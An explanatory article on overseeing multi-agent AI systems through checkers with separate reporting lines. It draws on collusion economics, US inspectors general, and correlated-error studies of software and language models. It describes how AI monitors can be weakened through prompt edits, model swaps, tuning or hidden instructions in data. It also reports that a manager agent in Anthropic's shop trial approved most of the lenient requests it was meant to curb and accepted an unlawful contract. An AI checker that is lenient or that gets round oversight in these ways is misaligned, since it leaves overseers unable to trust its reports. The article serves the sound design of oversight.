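# Separate reporting chains in the oversight of multi-agent AI systems

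## What a separate reporting chain is

A separate reporting chain is a line of authority in which whoever checks a piece of work reports on it to someone other than the person who runs that work. Companies have long used such chains to oversee their own staff, most visibly in internal audit. They can also use them to oversee groups of AI agents that work together.

Suppose a manufacturer buys its supplies through an AI system. The head of operations asks for two hundred pump seals by Friday. An orchestrator tells a buying agent to find a supplier and place the order, and tells a payment agent to pay the invoice. A checking agent reads the orders and payments. It takes no instructions from the orchestrator or the head of operations, and it sends its reports to the audit committee, the board members who oversee the company's accounts and controls.

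The company is invented, and its use of agents is somewhat ahead of current practice. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, drew on consultations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and start-ups. It found that, as of mid-2026, organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Coding tools that start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel were an exception.

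### The two chains

An agent is an AI system that plans, uses tools and acts over several steps with limited supervision. Reid and colleagues describe its core as a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. This loop separates the buying agent from a program that fills in order forms. If the usual supplier has run out of pump seals, the buying agent can look for another supplier.

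An orchestrator is the agent or program that assigns work to the other agents. According to *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in multi-agent systems, a central orchestrator usually breaks the request into intermediate goals, hands out subtasks, monitors progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. So an orchestrator already does some checking, but it is checking work that it planned and assigned.

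A principal is a person, body or agent whose instructions an agent should follow or whose approval it needs. Reid and colleagues use the word only for the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, which makes it easier to assign blame. The wider sense fits the purchasing system better, because the payment agent takes its daily orders from the orchestrator, which is software. The payment agent's principals are the orchestrator and, above it, the head of operations. If large payments also need the checking agent's approval, the checking agent is also a principal of the payment agent for those payments.

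The operating chain is the line of authority that assigns the work and is responsible for getting it done. Here it runs from the buying and payment agents up through the orchestrator to the head of operations, then to the chief executive and the board. The oversight chain checks the work and reports to someone outside the operating chain. It runs from the checking agent to the audit committee and then to the full board.

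Both chains end at the board, so the board is their common superior, meaning a person or body with authority over both chains. The chief executive is not a common superior because he or she has no authority over the audit committee. "Separate" therefore means separate up to the point where the chains meet, and the height of that point matters a good deal. If the checking agent reported to the deputy head of operations, the chains would meet one level up, at the head of operations, whose purchases the agent checks.

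### Four kinds of checker

A checker is any human or AI that examines the agents' work. Checkers differ in when they act and what they are allowed to do.

A monitor watches continuously. In the purchasing system, it would read the traffic between the buying agent and the payment agent and raise an alarm when the price on an invoice differs from the price on the order. The company must also decide whether the monitor can pause the payment. An inspector investigates, usually because something looks odd. For example, if someone notices that a new supplier has won nine orders in a month, the inspector pulls the competing quotes, talks to staff, and perhaps runs the buying agent again on the same request to see whether it picks the same supplier. An inspector needs the right to demand records for this work, which a monitor with a fixed feed may not have.

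An auditor reviews work afterwards. It might compare a sample of last quarter's orders with the company's purchasing rules. The money has been spent by then, so an auditor produces findings and recommendations. A gatekeeper must approve a payment before the payment agent can make it. This is the only one of the jobs that inherently includes a veto, but the work has to wait for the gatekeeper.

Reid and colleagues' categories of safeguards match these jobs fairly well. A gatekeeper would be a prevention control, which acts before a failure. A monitor would fall mostly under recovery controls, which detect a failure under way and limit the harm. They class audit as an assurance activity, which tests whether the other controls work. An auditor of the purchasing system should therefore examine the gatekeeper's record as well as the buying agent's.

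Humans or software can do these jobs, and one checker can do several. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a trial in which AI agents ran small shops in the company's offices, had a human gatekeeper. The team gave the shopkeeper agent no payment interface, so it always had to check with a person before buying stock.

### The parts of a reporting line

"Reports to the audit committee" sounds like a single fact about the checking agent. With an AI checker it is several facts, and each can have a different answer:

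- who writes its instructions;
- who receives its reports;
- who can alter it or switch it off;
- who pays for it and hosts it.

In one version of the purchasing system, the checking agent could send its reports straight to the audit committee but get its prompt from the orchestrator. An engineer might set this up without any bad intent, because the orchestrator already writes the prompts for all the other agents. The prompt covers only whether every payment matches an order, not whether the order was sensible or whether anyone compared prices. Month after month, the checking agent finds nothing wrong, and its reports to the committee are accurate. But the orchestrator has decided what the agent looks for, and the committee cannot see that from the reports.

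The reverse arrangement fails because, although the committee writes careful instructions, the reports go through the head of operations, who summarises them before each board meeting. In another arrangement, the committee controls both the instructions and the reports, but the checking agent runs on the operations department's servers and budget. When costs rise, the department moves the agent to a cheaper model, or has it read one order in fifty instead of every order, without changing the reporting line on the organisation chart.

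Permissions can also tie a checker to the operating chain. Reid and colleagues note that when an agent can create other agents, the new ones should generally get a subset of their creator's permissions. That is sensible for a buying agent, but a checking agent that the orchestrator created this way could read and block only what the orchestrator can.

Few manufacturers train their own models, so the model behind the checking agent probably belongs to an AI company. Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent in such cases. If the vendor can update the model, it too can change what the checker detects, whatever the audit committee has decided about the checker's prompt.

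### Four layouts of the same system

The table compares four arrangements for the purchasing system, all of them called oversight, using the parts of the line. Each is shown in a simple form, though real systems mix them.

| Layout | Who writes the checker's instructions | Who receives its reports | Who can alter it or switch it off | Who pays and hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review: the payment agent rechecks its own payments | Orchestrator | Orchestrator | Orchestrator or head of operations | Operations |
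| Reviewer inside the operating chain: a second agent reviews the payments for the orchestrator | Orchestrator or head of operations | Orchestrator or head of operations | Head of operations | Operations |
| Own line inside the company: the checking agent | Audit committee | Audit committee | Audit committee | The company, from a budget outside operations |
| Checker from outside: an audit firm with its own tools | The firm, on terms agreed with the committee | Audit committee | The firm; the committee can end the contract | The company pays, the firm hosts |

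Self-review can be useful despite its poor reputation. In Project Vend, Anthropic counted a forced double-check among the most effective changes it made. The shopkeeper agent had tended to respond to requests for new products by hastily quoting a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, it had to research both before answering, and its quotes became more realistic, with higher prices and longer waits. A forced double-check can catch hasty mistakes, but it is less likely to help when the agent would make the same judgement the second time.

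The same trial also had a reviewer inside the operating chain. Anthropic gave the shopkeeper a manager, a "CEO" agent that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions, partly to stop the shopkeeper from giving stock away. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop all the revenue from the sale. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents also accepted a proposed contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 United States law forbids, and a member of staff caught the mistake.

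Anthropic's explanation was that the manager and shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. That is plausible, but the trial cannot confirm it, because the manager was also in the same chain and was responsible for the same sales. The trial was not a controlled experiment either, since the team changed models, tools and prompts along the way. It is one observed case of a reviewer inside the chain approving most of what it was meant to restrain, with no comparison to a checker that reported elsewhere.

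Some designs deliberately put oversight inside the operating chain. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) makes the orchestrator the supervisory layer. The orchestrator checks that the combined decisions of the agents below it respect the insurer's legal, financial and operational limits, while a separate compliance agent applies the rules to individual actions. This is a reasonable way to catch conflicts that no single agent can detect. But the design also lets language models attached to the orchestrator write audit statements for outside stakeholders. The orchestrator reviews the agents below it from inside the chain, and these statements are self-review when they cover its own planning and assignments.

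Giving a checker its own reporting line inside the company applies the separation of duties, an old rule in human organisations that no single actor should be able both to start a consequential action and to approve it. Reid and colleagues include this rule among the practices that organisations can extend to agents without reinventing them. A separate reporting chain goes further by keeping the checker out of the chain it checks, because whoever is responsible for getting the work done has an interest in hearing that the work is fine.

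Hiring an outside checker changes who employs the checker, but not necessarily whom it reports to. If the head of operations hires the audit firm, reads its drafts and decides whether to renew its contract, the firm is still inside the operating chain. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) distinguishes internal audit as a defined function, independent of senior management and reporting to the board, from the looser sense in which "internal" just means "not external". A company can hand that function to a contractor and it is still internal audit.

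Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare ways for developers of the most advanced AI models to staff internal audit. An in-house team exposes less sensitive information but may face more doubts about its independence than a fully outsourced one. They favour a mixture, with a head of audit on the staff and outside specialists who see different amounts of confidential material. They base this on auditing standards and reasoning about trade-offs, and do not measure how many faults each arrangement catches. A recent variant, the embedded evaluator, is an outside organisation that works inside an AI developer with access close to an employee's.

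### The split line in corporate internal audit

A checker with its own reporting line still needs practical support from the management it checks. The audit committee is a handful of directors who meet a few times a year, so they cannot run a server or approve expenses, and someone in management has to.

Corporate internal audit dates from the 1930s, as Gomez and colleagues recount, and is now standard in listed firms, financial services and public bodies. It splits the reporting line in two. The head of audit, usually called the chief audit executive, reports functionally to the board, typically through its audit committee, and administratively to a senior manager. Under the functional line, the committee approves the audit charter, which sets out the function's authority and scope, approves the plan of what to audit, and receives the findings. The administrative line covers the day-to-day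 running of the department.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets standards for the profession, recommended in *Standard 1110*, its 2017 guidance, that the administrative line end at the chief executive. That gives the head of audit enough rank to raise difficult matters with other senior managers, and it keeps the audit team out of any department it will have to audit. A controller, the manager in charge of a company's accounting, would be a bad choice because auditors routinely examine the controller's work. The guidance also covers pay, since an auditor whose bonus depends heavily on satisfaction surveys filled in by the audited departments may hesitate to report bad news.

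The IIA has since replaced its 2017 standards with a set published in 2024, and IIA-Australia's *Factsheet* (2026) is still based on the 2024 set. The IIA's *Chief Audit Executive's Guide to Domain III* (2024) prepares heads of audit for objections from directors and managers. They may ask why the head of audit cannot simply report to management and brief the board on matters of interest. The IIA replies that the board would then have no assurance of getting an unbiased account. They may also ask why directors who seldom meet the head of audit should have a say in that person's evaluation and pay. The IIA answers that if management could dismiss the head of audit without the board, the line to the board might appear to exist "in form but not substance".

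If management refuses the head of audit's request for more resources, the board also decides whether management must provide them or the company can accept less audit coverage. The head of audit still normally works with management and discusses findings with them before taking them to the board, but goes to the board directly when the matter concerns a senior manager or when management is trying to limit what the auditors can see.

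If the purchasing system used the same split, the audit committee would approve the checking agent's instructions, receive its reports and have to consent to any change or shutdown, while the chief executive's office would provide the servers and the budget. The analogy is weakest on the administrative side. A chief executive who controls an auditor's office and expenses still cannot directly change what the auditor thinks, but whoever administers the checking agent's machine may well be able to edit its prompt or replace its model. A company that copies the split therefore has to separate the right to run the checking agent from the right to change it, which human audit departments never needed to do.

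Reid and colleagues point out that the threat of dismissal does not deter an AI agent, and for the same reason it should not stop an AI checker from reporting problems. The board's say over removal still matters, because a manager who dislikes a strict checking agent can replace it with a lenient one in an afternoon, and the replaced agent will not alert the audit committee.

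## Why a checker should not answer to those it checks

The case for giving a checker its own reporting line rests on four premises:

1. The people who run the work can gain when faults stay unseen.
2. They can influence a checker that answers to them.
3. A separate line removes that influence.
4. Someone at the end of the separate line will act on what the checker reports.

Whether operations gains from an unseen fault depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the head of operations at the pump-seal company earns a bonus for on-time delivery. A buying agent that skips the competing quotes delivers sooner, and the overpayment only appears in the company's margins a year later, so the head of operations has little reason to look for it. Defective seals, however, stop the department's own production line within days, and a reviewer inside the operating chain may work well for faults like that.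 An orchestrator earns no bonus, but a developer who tunes it to complete as many orders as possible creates a similar incentive, since every order that a checker stops counts against it.

The operating chain can influence a checker that answers to it through the checker's instructions, budget or replacement. But those being checked can also influence a checker that does not report to them. Jean Tirole's economics working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) cites sociologist Michel Crozier's research on a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers, even though they answered to management, and that it was very hard to learn from them what went on in their shops. A checker with a separate reporting line may therefore still cover for those it checks.

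### Tirole's model of bought silence

Tirole describes a hierarchy with three levels, which economists call principal, supervisor and agent. This section calls them owner, inspector and worker to avoid confusion with AI agents. The worker makes pieces, but the owner cannot tell how carefully. The owner employs the inspector only to examine a sample of the pieces and report how many are faulty.

Suppose first that the owner can see every payment between the worker and the inspector. The owner can then pay the inspector a flat wage. An inspector who earns the same whatever the report contains has no reason to lie, so the owner can safely base the worker's pay on the report.

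If the worker and the inspector can make a private deal, the flat wage becomes a weakness, because an inspector who earns the same whatever they report will accept almost any offer to keep quiet. Tirole calls such payments hidden transfers and expects most of them to take some form other than money. In his most extreme case, the owner sees only that the pieces have arrived, and the inspector can always understate the faults. The worker and inspector send whichever report pays them the most in total and split the proceeds. The owner then learns nothing, whatever wage they offer, and would do better not to hire an inspector.

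In the 1986 article, the inspector sometimes finds proof and can hide it but cannot forge it, so the owner can keep the inspector honest by paying for proof. If the worker would give up at most *b* to keep the proof hidden, and only a fraction *k* of that benefits the inspector, the reward *r* for producing the proof must satisfy *r* ≥ *kb*. The fraction *k* is close to 1 for cash bribes but lower for clumsier favours, which lets the owner offer a smaller reward.

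### A case with numbers

In this example with invented numbers, one batch in five is faulty, and each faulty batch that passes inspection costs the owner 1,000. If the inspector reports a fault, the worker has to remake the batch unpaid and would pay up to 300 to avoid that. The inspector costs 100 per batch and always finds proof when a batch is faulty.

| Arrangement | Wage | Rewards | Losses from faults | Total cost per batch |
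|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Flat wage, no bribes possible | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Flat wage, worker bribes inspector | 100 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Flat wage plus 300 for each proven fault | 100 | 60 | 0 | 160 |

The owner is worse off with a bribed inspector than with no inspector. The inspector's reward solves this problem because the worker cannot profitably offer a larger bribe, and the owner pays the reward on only one batch in five.

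The reward has a flaw if the worker and the checker can make their deal before the work starts. They can then turn out a faulty batch, collect 300 for the proof and give up 300 in unpaid work to remake it. Together they lose nothing, so the punishment no longer discourages careless work. If the owner sets the reward any higher, they profit from making faults.

Harsher punishment helps less than one might expect because it makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) showed in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that raising a manager's punishment also raises the bribe the manager may offer an auditor. If the worker in the example stands to lose 600 instead of 300, the inspector's reward must also double. The total cost rises to 220 per batch, more than the owner would lose with no inspector. The harsher punishment is better than the milder one only if it deters workers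 enough that they spoil fewer than one batch in ten.

Stopping every bribe may not be worth the money either. Kofman and Lawarree (1996) point out in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* that an owner who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones has to reward both for refusing bribes. Suppose four inspectors in five would refuse any bribe. Without rewards, the fifth costs the owner 40 per batch in missed faults, less than the 60 that the rewards would cost. But if a missed fault costs 10,000 instead of 1,000, the fifth inspector costs the owner 400 per batch, so the rewards are worth paying.

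### Outside auditors and divided regulators

In Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model, shareholders can use two kinds of auditor to check a manager. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and never collude.

The worked case shows why an owner might want both an inside and an outside inspector. Suppose an outside inspector charges 400 per visit. Sending one to every batch would cost twice as much as the faults do, but sending one to a random tenth of the batches that the inside inspector has passed costs about 32 per batch. An inside inspector who hides a fault then has a one-in-ten chance of losing the job. If the job is worth 3,000, hiding a fault costs the inspector 300 on average. The worker will offer a bribe of at most 270, because one time in ten the outside inspector finds the fault and the worker has to remake the batch anyway.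 The inside inspector therefore turns the bribe down, and the owner pays 132 per batch in all, less than with the reward.

The case for an outside auditor depends on the auditor being incorruptible, which Kofman and Lawarree assume rather than show. An audit firm that hopes for next year's contract also has something to lose, so it matters who pays outside evaluators. Separate reporting lines are also not enough on their own, because in the same model auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

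Another remedy is to divide the checking among several people, even if all of them may be corruptible. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled a government that splits regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators. In this model, each regulator has less room to do harm, and competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent.

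In a rough example, a firm would pay 300 for one regulator's silence if the other has found nothing, but only 100 if the other has already exposed most of the secret. A regulator who does not know what the other has found must ask for no more than 100 to be sure that the firm accepts. The government can then keep that regulator honest with a reward of 100 instead of 300. Laffont and Martimort state that their result depends on regulators making only offers that the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. A regulator willing to risk refusal might ask for more.

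Dividing oversight also has drawbacks. In a related model, Martimort (*Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, 1999) found that two regulators leave the firm with less profit from its private information than one would, but also make its output less efficient.

These results concern invented parties with assumed motives, and they do not measure how often real auditors collude. They do show that the premise about removing influence is overstated. A separate line stops the operating chain from giving the checker orders, but the chain can still befriend the checker or do it favours, and Tirole argues that long acquaintance makes such deals easier to keep. He sees this as a reason for organisations to use consulting firms, and for governments to keep an independent corps of civil servants who move from post to post.

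### Who checks the checker?

The economist David Rahman argues in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) that a contract can make a monitor responsible for the monitoring, even when it takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor saw. This offers a reply to the objection that a separate reporting line only moves the problem, since every inspector would need another inspector.

In the simplest version of Rahman's scheme, the owner occasionally asks the worker in secret to spoil a batch, and pays the inspector for reporting it. The inspector cannot tell the planted faults from real ones, so they have to examine everything to earn the money. The owner already knows which batches were spoiled on request, so no second inspector is needed to check the first. Rahman calls this virtual enforcement because the scheme requires a few deliberate faults, so the owner can get as close as they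 like to faultless work without quite reaching it. An earlier conference version, *But who will monitor the monitor?* (2009), concludes more bluntly that "nobody needs to monitor the monitor".

Testing an inspector with planted batches fails if the worker tells the inspector which ones are planted. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, models private deals of this kind in a chain of guardians who watch one another. Any two neighbours can bargain away a punishment, and nobody has ethical motives. He finds that no one guards the guardians if rewards and punishments have an upper limit.

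Strulovici and Rahman seem to contradict each other because they assume different things about who can make deals with whom. Strulovici's assumption that every guardian can be bribed is also extreme. A chain of human checkers can end at someone who would refuse a bribe, and organisations rely on that more than the models suggest. For the pump-seal company, the lesson is to keep whoever plants the test cases well away from whoever does the work.

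### Inspectors general in the United States

Inspectors general look for fraud, waste and misconduct inside United States government agencies. Congress created the system in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, because it wanted independent auditors inside the departments (The Washington Times, 2025). An inspector general works under the general supervision of the agency's head but must keep both the head and Congress informed. Regular reports go through the head, who can add comments before sending them to Congress, so each report has a reader outside the agency. The law also lets the President dismiss the inspectors.

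On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including all but two of those in the cabinet agencies, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Each got a two-sentence email that gave "changing priorities" as the reason. The heads of the agencies they had been examining then carried out the removals by cutting off the inspectors' access to agency devices, networks and buildings, according to *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed.

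Congress had tried to prevent this. Trump had dismissed two inspectors general in 2020, saying he had lost confidence in them. The law now requires 30 days' notice to Congress and, since a 2022 amendment, "detailed and case-specific reasons", as quoted by the news site Law & Crime. In January 2025 Congress received neither the notice nor the reasons.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued in February 2025. In September, Judge Ana Reyes found that the President had violated the Inspector General Act but declined to reinstate them. If she had, the President could have lawfully removed them again after giving 30 days' notice, and she wrote that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). Reyes put off the remaining claims until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case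 about the President's power to remove the heads of independent agencies.

At the end of June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress may not protect members of bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the President. PJ Media's *Federal Court Defies Supreme Court, Rules Trump Can't Fire DEI Officers* (2026), a partisan commentary, quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that officers who exercise the President's power remain accountable only if he can remove them. The President could already remove inspectors general, so the open question in their case is whether Congress can still require him to give notice and reasons. The Clearinghouse listed that case as ongoing in the summer of 2026.

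Stronger legal protection might not have saved them. The law limited the grounds for dismissing the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which protects whistleblowers, but an appeals court let the administration remove him while his lawsuit continued, according to PBS's *Appeals court allows removal of watchdog agency head fired by Trump*.

America First Legal, a conservative advocacy group, filed a brief for a former inspector general who supports the President's power to dismiss inspectors at will. It argued that reinstating the plaintiffs would undermine the accountability of executive officials. The concern is reasonable, since an inspector whom nobody can remove may be lazy or partisan without any remedy. But this shows only that someone must be able to remove a checker. In the federal government, the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution may require that person to be the President,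 who also runs the agencies. A company can give the power to its board instead.

The episode also counts against the assumption that someone at the end of the reporting chain will act. Congress still had the right to receive reports, and it had already strengthened the law once. After the dismissals, a group of senators filed a brief supporting the inspectors' suit, but the inspectors did not get their jobs back. This does not show whether the remaining inspectors now write milder reports, which would be hard to measure. Newhouse (2025), in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, reported that lawmakers from both parties expected later moves by the administration to chill the watchdog offices.

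### Influence over an AI checker

An AI checker can be lenient without being bribed, as the manager agent in Anthropic's shop trial was. In the economic models, a checker's behavior depends mostly on rewards and the fear of losing a job, but a company cannot count on either to keep a checking agent strict.

Tirole's distinction between payments the owner can and cannot see carries over better. In his easy case, the inspector drew a flat wage, the owner could see every side payment, and honesty cost the owner almost nothing. A checking agent draws no wage. If nobody can alter it without the audit committee's knowledge, the company is close to the easy case. The danger is a change that the committee cannot see, such as a new line in the prompt or a switch to a weaker model. That change can make the checker lenient without any deal, so the checker has no secret for an investigator to uncover.

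Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, studied a similar problem among humans, in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance to stop looking. They found that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to turn up information easily. The finding depends on a supervisor who wants the reward for finding something, so it is less reassuring for AI systems, even though their logs are easy to read. A checking agent instructed not to look at prices will not look at them, however easy that would be.

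Training can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers tune the checking agent on feedback from operations staff, who honestly mark each alarm as useful or as a nuisance. Alarms about missing quotes delay orders and rarely save the department anything, so staff mark them as nuisances, and after a few rounds of tuning the agent raises fewer of them. Choosing which checker to keep can have a similar effect. If the department tries five checkers and keeps the one that interrupts work least, it may have kept the most accurate one or the one that misses most. These are inferences from how companies tune and choose software, and the size of the effects is unknown.

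Rahman's planted faults can help here as a measurement rather than an incentive. The audit committee could slip twenty false invoices into the payment traffic and count how many each checker catches. The committee has to choose the invoices itself and keep them from the operations department, or someone may tune the checker to pass the test. Planted invoices test only for faults that somebody thought of, and they do not rule out shared-cause misses, where two parties overlook a fault for the same reason, such as a common model.

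The audit committee meets too rarely to act on an alarm about a payment due on Friday. The checking agent therefore needs a named person outside operations who reads its alarms daily and can act on them. This requirement follows from the fourth premise and doesn't depend on how honest the checker is.

A company can protect its checking agent from removal better than Congress protected the inspectors general. The rule about notice did them little good, because they lost their access in January and didn't get a ruling until September. A company can build its systems so that no change to the checking agent takes effect without the audit committee's consent. Operations may still need an emergency switch in case the agent fails and blocks every payment. The switch can automatically alert the committee and hold large payments until someone outside operations has looked at them, so that the department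 gains little by turning the checker off.

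## How independent a checker is

A checking agent can report to the audit committee, have its own budget and be outside the operations department's control, and still miss every fault that the payment agent misses. This can happen if both agents run on the same model, or if the checking agent reads only records that operations staff can edit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem, 2026) therefore splits independence into three properties and grades each from 0 to 3. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three.

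### Three scales from 0 to 3

The scales cover who controls the checker, which technical components it shares with the system it checks, and who could have altered the checker's evidence without being noticed. The components include the model, the data that shaped its behaviour, the tools it calls, the filters around it and the computers that host it.

| Grade | Who controls the checker | What it shares with the checked system | What tampering the evidence would reveal |
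|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Everything, including the model version, prompts and hosting | None, since the evidence is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Some components, such as the tools | Changes by the agent |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the checked company hires and pays | Neither the model vendor nor the tools | Later changes by anyone, including the operator and the provider |
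| 3 | A body that a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | As at grade 2, with several vendors' models and a fixed program for the most important checks | Also records that the provider invented from the start |

If the pump-seal company's checking agent is a copy of the payment agent with the same tools and host, it gets 0 for components. The audit then gets 0 too, no matter how well the audit committee has protected the checking agent. If a vendor won't disclose what went into its model, the component grade cannot exceed 1, because Ghanem refuses to count unknown components as different ones.

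The control scale has a gap in cases where many companies would want to use it. Grade 1 describes a team in the same reporting line as the people it checks, and grade 2 describes a separate organisation. A checking agent that belongs to the company but answers to the audit committee fits neither description. An audit firm that the head of operations hires and can drop would get a 2, even though it answers to the operating chain. A company that uses the scale should therefore also record the parts of the checker's reporting line.

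### The arithmetic of shared-cause misses

Suppose the payment agent and the checking agent each overlook one faulty invoice in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one faulty invoice in a hundred gets past both. If they always miss the same invoices, one in ten gets past both and the checking agent adds nothing. The correlation *r* measures where a pair of agents lies between these extremes, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones.

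To find the probability in between, count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. With a miss rate of *p*, each agent's score has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus *p*². By the definition of correlation, it also equals *r* times the variance. Therefore:

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.44, this gives 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 0.05. About five faulty invoices in a hundred get past both agents, five times as many as if the agents' misses were unrelated. The checking agent still catches nine in ten faulty invoices overall, but only about half of those the payment agent misses, which are the ones the company needs it to catch.

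Agents with different miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ need the general form:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If the company buys a better checking agent that misses only 5%, and *r* stays at 0.44, the share that gets past both falls from 5.0% to 3.4%. If the misses were unrelated, it would be 0.5%.

The value of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which had nine language models pick the better of two answers and measured the average correlation between their errors.

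Correlation also reduces the value of a panel. Suppose a company averages the verdicts of *n* checkers. If their misses are unrelated, the variance of that average is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Correlated misses add a covariance for every pair of checkers, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. A smaller panel of *m* independent checkers would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*, and setting the two equal gives the number of independent checkers that the panel is worth:

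*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For nine judges with *r* = 0.44, this is 9/4.52, or about two. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 2.24 independent ones, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1/*r*, which is 2.27.

### Why more checkers of the same kind reach a floor

The limit of about two opinions describes how steady the checkers' average verdict is. But a company that holds a payment as soon as any checker objects needs to know how likely all the checkers are to miss the same fault.

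For this, Ghanem borrows a model from reliability engineering. With probability *s*, something that the agents share makes all of them miss a fault. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability *q*. The probability that *k* agents all miss it is then:

P(all miss) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ᵏ

Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change *s*. For example, a supplier's note might contain a hidden instruction that misleads every copy of a model, in which case adding a tenth copy would not help. With *p* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.44, *s* is about 4.6%, so nearly half of each agent's misses have a shared cause.

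Taiko Toeda, who reran the numerical study, pointed out that the same correlation can arise without any floor. Faults may differ in difficulty, so that each has its own chance of getting past an agent, and the hard ones get past most agents but not all. The table shows the chance that a fault gets past every checker, including the payment agent.

| Agents who look | Unrelated misses | Shared cause | Varying difficulty |
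|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The last two columns have the same values for one and two agents and differ only from three agents on, so measurements on pairs cannot distinguish them. Ghanem accepts this and treats 4.6% as the highest floor consistent with the pairwise data. Some floor exists wherever a fault defeats every copy of a model, but its height has to be measured separately.

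If the shared-cause column is right, a single checker with unrelated misses would beat any number of copies, because it would let only 1% through, but that checker is an ideal. In Ghanem's model, a fault that needs judgement gets past both the payment agent and a checker from a different vendor 4.9% of the time, or 1.4% of the time if the checker combines several vendors' models with a fixed program.

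### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with ordinary software. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program for a critical system, which runs them all and follows the majority. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that condition. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to discuss the work. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it joined the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a version they had tested heavily.

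Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their recorded rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two cases eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail in borderline cases because computers round. Others considered only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. A common teacher cannot explain the shared mistakes, because all those that Knight and Leveson examined involved versions from both universities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove individual slips but leave common misconceptions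 in place.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not hold for others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and the pair answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would probably not remove many of the faults that made programs fail together.

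Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five coding systems and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entrance test. Two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

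When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in groups of three and followed the majority, the average number of failures per million cases still fell from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. So a second checker can be worth having even if its misses are correlated with the first's, but a company that multiplies the two miss rates together will overestimate how much protection the second checker adds.

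### Language models that make the same mistakes

An AI checker is like one of these program versions, except that the company does not know how independently its maker built it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured how often different language models err on the same tasks.

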